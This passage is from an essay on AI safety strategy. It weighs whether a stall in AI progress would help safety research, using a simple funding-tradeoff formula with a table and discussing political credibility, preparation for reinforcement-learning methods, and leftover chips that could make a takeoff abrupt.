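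Stable systems would make much of this work easier. Researchers who study the inner workings of a model often finish after a better model has replaced it. In a stall, they could study the same model for years, and governments could write tests that did not go out of date. A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 post expected many easy discoveries about how models work inside if labs paused training larger ones, and a stall would provide the same opportunity.

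Safety funding might fall at the same time, though, especially at labs that were cutting research. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in T years without a stall, and a stall delays it by D years. If safety funding falls by a fraction c for the whole period, the total amount of safety work before superintelligence still increases as long as

c < D / (T + D)

With T set at three years, the largest cuts that a stall could make up for are as follows.

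| Length of the stall | Largest cut in safety funding |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% |
| 3 years | 50% |
| 10 years | 77% |
| 25 years | 89% |

If safety funding fell by 44%, as total corporate AI investment did between 2021 and 2023, a stall of about two and a half years would make up for the lost research. If it fell by 85%, as funding for self-driving vehicles did, the stall would have to last seventeen years. It would have to last longer still if safety funding would otherwise have grown. But some research has to be done in sequence, so a small team with ten years may solve problems that a large team could not solve in three.

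Political attention could be harder to keep than money. People who had warned of imminent superintelligence would seem to have been wrong, and politicians who had supported them might not want to do so again. In the comments on his 2023 post, Byrnes worried about a similar loss of credibility after a pause, though another commenter thought useful research results would prevent it. When someone objected that AI winters had lasted for decades and that progress might stall again, Byrnes agreed that rapid progress wasn't guaranteed but called a guarantee "the wrong threshold" for deciding whether to prepare. Governments plan for climate change over 25 years or more, but they have usually seen some of its effects already, whereas in a stall the evidence of danger from AI would seem to weaken.

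Safety researchers might also spend the extra time on the wrong systems. Byrnes expects the next method to rely much more on reinforcement learning than language models do, which he thinks would make it harder to control, so he wants safety work on such methods to begin before they seem relevant. During a stall, researchers would have to guess which of many obscure methods to prepare for, and some of what they had learned about language models would probably not apply to the next one.

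Chips left over from the boom could also make the next advance more abrupt. The reply to *Foom & Doom 1* that predicted a gradual takeoff conceded that developers could scale up a new method faster if the big data centres were still "lying around". Without those chips, developers would have to buy more as the method improved, which would give safety researchers time to study weaker versions. Most AI chips would wear out within several years, so this danger would be greatest early in a stall and much smaller after ten years, unless Byrnes is right that the new method needs hardly any computation.

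A stall of two to five years might be worse for safety than a longer one. Most of the chips could still be running when the shorter stall ended, and a 40% to 63% cut in safety funding would be enough to cancel the benefit of the extra time.
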